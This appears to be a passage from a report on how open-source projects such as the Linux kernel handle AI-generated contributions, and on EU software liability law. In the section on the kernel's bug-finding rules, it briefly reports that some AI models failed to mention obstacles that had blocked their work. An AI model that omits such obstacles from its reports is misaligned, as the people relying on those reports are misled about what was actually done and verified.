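| Allow AI help with code | 78% | 83.3% |
| Require contributors to disclose AI use | 51% | 48.8% |
| Require human involvement | 74% | 67.3% (high level) |
| Hold the contributor accountable | not measured | 43.4% |

These shares cover only projects that have a policy, and the searches found no policy for most popular projects. The two studies also used different categories, so the small differences between the columns may not reflect real change.

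More than half of the 281 policies don't mention accountability, and none says that contributors are not accountable. Those that address the subject often combine several kinds of responsibility. The maintainers of the documentation tool Docusaurus expect contributors to be able to explain every line, get the tests to pass and respond to reviews. For the Python tool uv, contributors are responsible for what they publish, while the maintainers write that "we are responsible for any code we merge and release". This is closer to Ines and Tom's situation than a rule that makes only one person responsible.

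A few projects expect less of contributors. The policy of Gemini Voyager, a browser extension, doesn't require them to understand every line their agent generates. A contributor who doesn't can still approve the code and perhaps repair it with another agent, but can't fully explain it.

To keep conversations between people, 27.8% of the 281 policies forbid AI-written comments, discussions or reviews. Some of these policies welcome AI-written code. The restriction protects the signal that Rahman and colleagues' respondents valued most, because contributors who must answer questions themselves will find it harder to hide that they don't understand the change.

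Projects differ on whether AI should appear in the permanent record. A message on LKML, the Linux kernel's mailing list, quotes a report that Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, requires contributors to disclose AI use but forbids them to list an AI as co-author. The project behind the Python library Requests tells contributors to remove AI co-author credits and "take full ownership of every line". A co-author credit might suggest that the AI is partly responsible for the code.

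A written policy doesn't show how maintainers apply it. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure and richer review discussions, but those projects may have been more attentive before they wrote the policies. Many policies are also vague about when disclosure is necessary, using words such as "significant" or "meaningful" without defining them.

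### The Linux kernel's rule

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on many servers and phones, has one of the most detailed policies on AI-generated code. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, merged the policy on 10 February 2026, according to the policy file's history log. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that he opposes a ban on AI coding tools.

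Each proposed change to the Linux kernel, known as a patch, carries a "Signed-off-by" line in which a named contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only humans can legally certify this. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, add their own "Signed-off-by" line and take full responsibility for the patch.

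A second document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, requires contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they can't, maintainers may reject the patch without a detailed review. Maintainers may also ask for extra tests, review the patch after human-written ones, or suggest a better prompt instead of correcting the code.

Neither document explicitly requires contributors to fix faults discovered later, and volunteers can leave the project at any time. The signed statement covers where the code came from, not whether it works, and the kernel's licence disclaims any warranty. For an ordinary bug, "full responsibility" therefore concerns a contributor's standing in the project more than the law.

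The policy also sets out steps for an AI assistant that looks for bugs. For anything but a trivial bug, the assistant must try to build a test that reproduces the problem, and it must stop if the bug isn't real. It must then write a fix, test it and state anything it couldn't build or verify. This last step addresses the kind of omission OpenAI found in its own models, which sometimes didn't mention obstacles that had blocked their work. The assistant must never send a report itself, so a person has to decide whether the result is worth a maintainer's time.

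The rule on disclosure changed twice within the year. At first, an "Assisted-by" line had to name the AI tool and model version. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* shortened this to "Assisted-by: LLM", because the names gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and little useful information. In the discussion of the patch, documentation maintainer Jonathan Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was already deleting the lines before accepting patches.

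*Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the maintainers had decided by October to drop the requirement. Supporters argued that the data were unreliable and had no clear purpose. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected on LKML that the label already helped with many patches, because knowing that someone had used a language model affected how he reviewed their work. He added that a contributor who lied about it would be responsible for the lie.

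The maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report that this information should now go in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers can see it there when they need it, but it won't be in the code's permanent history. LPAR complains that this will make it harder to tell later whether AI-written code caused a serious defect. The concern is reasonable because an engineer investigating an old fault will usually start with the code's history and may never look for the cover letter.

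LPAR also argues that hiding which parts are AI-generated could make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the United States, where purely AI-generated material doesn't qualify for copyright. This goes too far, because much of the kernel predates coding agents, and missing labels on new patches don't cancel the copyright in older, human-written code.

None of these rules gives maintainers more time. The contributor's signature shows whom to ask about a patch, but somebody still has to read it. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one memory management reviewer left the role because of the time lost to poor AI-generated patches. The project now runs several AI models on each patch to find problems, according to Posch.

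### Liability under European law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, places the duty to compensate people harmed by software mainly on manufacturers, regardless of who signed a patch. Lawyers disagreed about whether the earlier directive, from 1985, covered software. The new one explicitly counts software as a product, including software that customers use online.

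Liability under the directive is strict. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If a company sends out an agent-written update for a home boiler and the update causes a fire, the company can't escape liability by proving that an AI wrote the faulty line or that an engineer reviewed it carefully. The company also remains responsible for defects introduced by updates under its control, and for failing to provide updates needed to keep the product safe.

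Review records can still matter in court. A judge can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if it fails to, the court must presume that the product was defective. The claimant can also benefit from a presumption when technical complexity makes a defect or its cause excessively difficult to prove, if they show that it is likely.

The directive wouldn't help the shop's business customers. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A company that loses a tax refund would have to rely on its contract with the shop and on national law. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It therefore doesn't apply to a volunteer who contributes to the Linux kernel, but it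 can apply to a manufacturer that sells a product containing Linux.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies to products that go on the market after that date, and the old rules still cover earlier products.

The Cyber Resilience Act, also adopted in 2024, aims to prevent security failures in most hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess security risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, check the outside components they use, and provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Authorities enforce the act with orders and fines rather than compensation for victims.

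Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. These rules also cover products that were already on sale. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Breaches of its central requirements can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

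The act would not cover the shop's billing system as long as the shop used it only internally. The shop would become a manufacturer with these duties if it sold the program to other retailers to install. A wrong tax number might be an ordinary bug, but a flaw that let one customer read another's records would be a security problem.

Neither law sets a lower standard for AI-written code, so a manufacturer must be able to account for its product whichever models planned, wrote and reviewed it. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation for at least ten years after a product goes on the market. The documentation must cover the design and the risk assessment but doesn't have to include agents' transcripts, so a company that wants to know years later why a model made a particular choice will have to save the model's reasoning as well.
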